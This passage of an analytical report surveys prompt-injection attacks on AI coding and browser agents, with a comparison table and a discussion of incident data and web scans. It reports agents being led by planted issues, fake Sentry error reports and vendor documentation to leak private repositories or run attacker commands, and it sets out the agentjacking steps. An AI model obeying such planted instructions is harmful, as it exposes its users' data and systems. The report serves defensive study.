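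A month earlier, Invariant Labs had demonstrated a similar leak through GitHub's MCP server. The attacker posts an issue, a public comment about a software project, in a user's public repository. When the user asks an agent to look through the open issues, the planted text leads the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish what it finds in the public one. The attack worked because the agent's login covered both kinds of repository, not because the server had a bug. A token limited to one repository at a time would have prevented the leak. The researchers used accounts they had set up themselves.

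In June 2026 Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) described an attack that it named agentjacking. It works through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. A website's code contains a public key that allows anyone to send Sentry a report. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, sets out the steps:

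1. The attacker copies the key from the website's code and sends a false error report.
2. The report contains a section formatted exactly like Sentry's own advice, with a command to run.
3. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, and the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server.
4. The agent runs the command with the developer's permissions.

Tenet reports an 85% success rate across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the agents ran the command even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. It also counted 2,388 organisations as exposed because their keys accept false reports, but only those that also connect a coding agent to Sentry are open to the attack.

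Assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code during what Tenet calls "controlled testing", according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*. Tenet, too, sells protection for agents. Sentry declined to fix the problem at its root, calling it "technically not defensible", and instead added a filter for one string, as The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports. An attacker can get around that filter by changing the string. A check outside the model that inspects each installation command would be harder to bypass.

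Another group of researchers got code into company networks by exploiting agents' trust in vendors' documentation. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes one of them, Alon Hertz, as saying agents treat such documents "as ground truth". The researchers' code only reported back that it had run. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and a few dozen more followed, according to a summary on nostr.ae. The reports included the chain of programs behind each installation, which identified the agents Claude, Codex and Hermes among the installers. This is good evidence that the route works on real networks, where malicious code installed the same way would have caused a breach.

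### The cases compared

| Case | When the hostile part entered | A check that could have caught it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q extension, 2025 | Before release | Narrower build token, review of the change | Real attack, no damage according to Amazon |
| Nx packages, 2025 | At installation or by update | Lockfile, blocked installation scripts | Real victims |
| postmark-mcp, 2025 | By update | Pinning, with a review of each new version | Real attack, number of stolen emails unknown |
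| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | During a run | Token limited to one repository | Demonstration |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | During a run | Block on unapproved outside addresses | Demonstration, since fixed |
| Malicious skills, 2026 | Usually at installation | Scan and human review before publication | Real attacks, victims uncounted |
| NVIDIA's AGENTS.md test | Package at installation, instructions during a run | Pinning a reviewed version, alerts on changed instruction files | Demonstration |
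| Copied repository with AMOS Stealer, 2026 | With the repository, before the run | Approval before running downloaded files | Apparently one real victim |
| Agentjacking, 2026 | During a run | Check on installation commands | Researchers' code ran at outside companies |
| Trusted vendor documentation, 2026 | During a run | Check on installation commands | Researchers' code ran at outside companies |
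| AGENTS.md in Downloads, 2026 | Unknown, but before the agent read it | List of known malicious packages | Real attempt, blocked |

The attacks with known or likely victims arrived through something a person had installed or copied. In the cases where the malicious text arrived only during a run, the attackers were researchers. These records show that run-time attacks are possible, but not that criminals have shifted their effort to them.

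The list is too short and selective to calculate rates from, and it favours older kinds of attack because they tend to leave more evidence. Investigators can identify a malicious package by its name and version number and examine a copy years later, but a planted comment may leave no trace once its author deletes it, unless the agent's logs kept the text. The checks also differ, since most of the attacks that came in through installation had a file that someone could have inspected or refused, while for text that arrives during a run, the table mostly lists limits on what the agent may do next.

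### Injections on live web pages

Researchers can also look for run-time attacks by counting planted instructions on public web pages. Google published such a search in April 2026, using Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion pages a month. A program looked for familiar phrases. Most of the matches were articles that explain prompt injection, so Google's model Gemini judged the intent of each passage and people checked the results.

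Many of the genuine injections were pranks, requests to summarise a page in a certain way, or attempts to make assistants recommend a business. One sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google did not find significant numbers of the advanced data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

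The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands. The search also left out most social media and could only find wording close to phrases Google already knew, so it would probably have missed a subtle injection written for one company's agent.

Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, is more alarming and reports that attackers are actively using the technique. Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells defences against it and lists them in the report. Unit 42 found 22 ways of hiding or phrasing injections on live pages. Its main case is a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained hidden text, aimed at AI ad reviewers, saying that a compliance team had already approved the advertisement. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this fooled a deployed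 reviewer. It graded the severity of injections by what the attacker wanted, because defenders can seldom see which ones succeed.

Forcepoint, also a security vendor, found a page containing a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for AI agents to carry it out, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. The page is a clear attempt at theft, but its discovery does not establish whether any agent paid.

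Chen and colleagues collected injections from pages that Perplexity's browser agent had read. These are stronger evidence that agents in use encounter planted text, though few of the injections worked when replayed unchanged. Together, these sources describe many attackers, mostly unskilled. That could change quickly, because the adaptive methods that defeat many current models are public. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection by August 2026.

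### Why few injections appear in incident databases

OWASP's August 2026 list for LLM applications was the first to test security practitioners' opinions against a record of incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three quarters of each risk's score and the incidents one quarter.

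Practitioners rank prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the gap to a "defense effect", and Infosecurity Magazine quotes its reasoning: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti, which sells security testing, goes further and concludes that low counts mean the defences are working.

Defences can reduce the number of successful attacks, as Anthropic's safeguards did for a browser agent running Opus 4.8. But OWASP's explanation would need evidence that defended products block many serious attempts, or that products without defences suffer more incidents. The scans of live pages found few serious attempts. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OWASP's own Ariel Fogel called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June. Fogel and OWASP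 could both be right if the protection comes from limits around the model, but many agents don't have such limits.

OWASP's other results also weaken the explanation. Practitioners ranked the disclosure of sensitive information second, and the incident data supported that ranking. Companies work hard to prevent leaks too, yet leaks are still common in the incident databases. For the explanation to hold, defences would have to work much better against injection than against leaks, even though leaks are the older and better-understood problem.

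The databases may also miss attacks that succeed, which would make the public count too low, as OWASP believes. They mainly record flaws in particular products, and a flaw may never get an entry if the vendor doesn't accept the report. OpenAI planned no change after NVIDIA's report, Sentry declined to fix the root cause, and four organisations rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports of poisoned tools. EchoLeak has an entry because Microsoft treated it as a flaw and fixed it. Successful injections can also go unnoticed and unreported because the agent may still complete the user's task, as GPT-5 usually did in the command-line tests.

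Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among practitioners but near the top in the incident data, the widest disagreement on the list. OWASP's category covers models' own mistakes as well as false sources, so the result doesn't measure attacks with planted claims. It suggests, though, that companies worry too little about agents acting on wrong information.

Companies could test OWASP's explanation with decoy agents that hold invented data, have no added defences and read the same pages and inboxes as the real ones. If attackers often succeeded against the decoys but seldom against the real agents, the defences would explain the low count. If hardly anyone attacked the decoys either, the low count would mostly reflect a shortage of capable attackers, and it would be weak evidence that the real agents will be safe once there are more of them.
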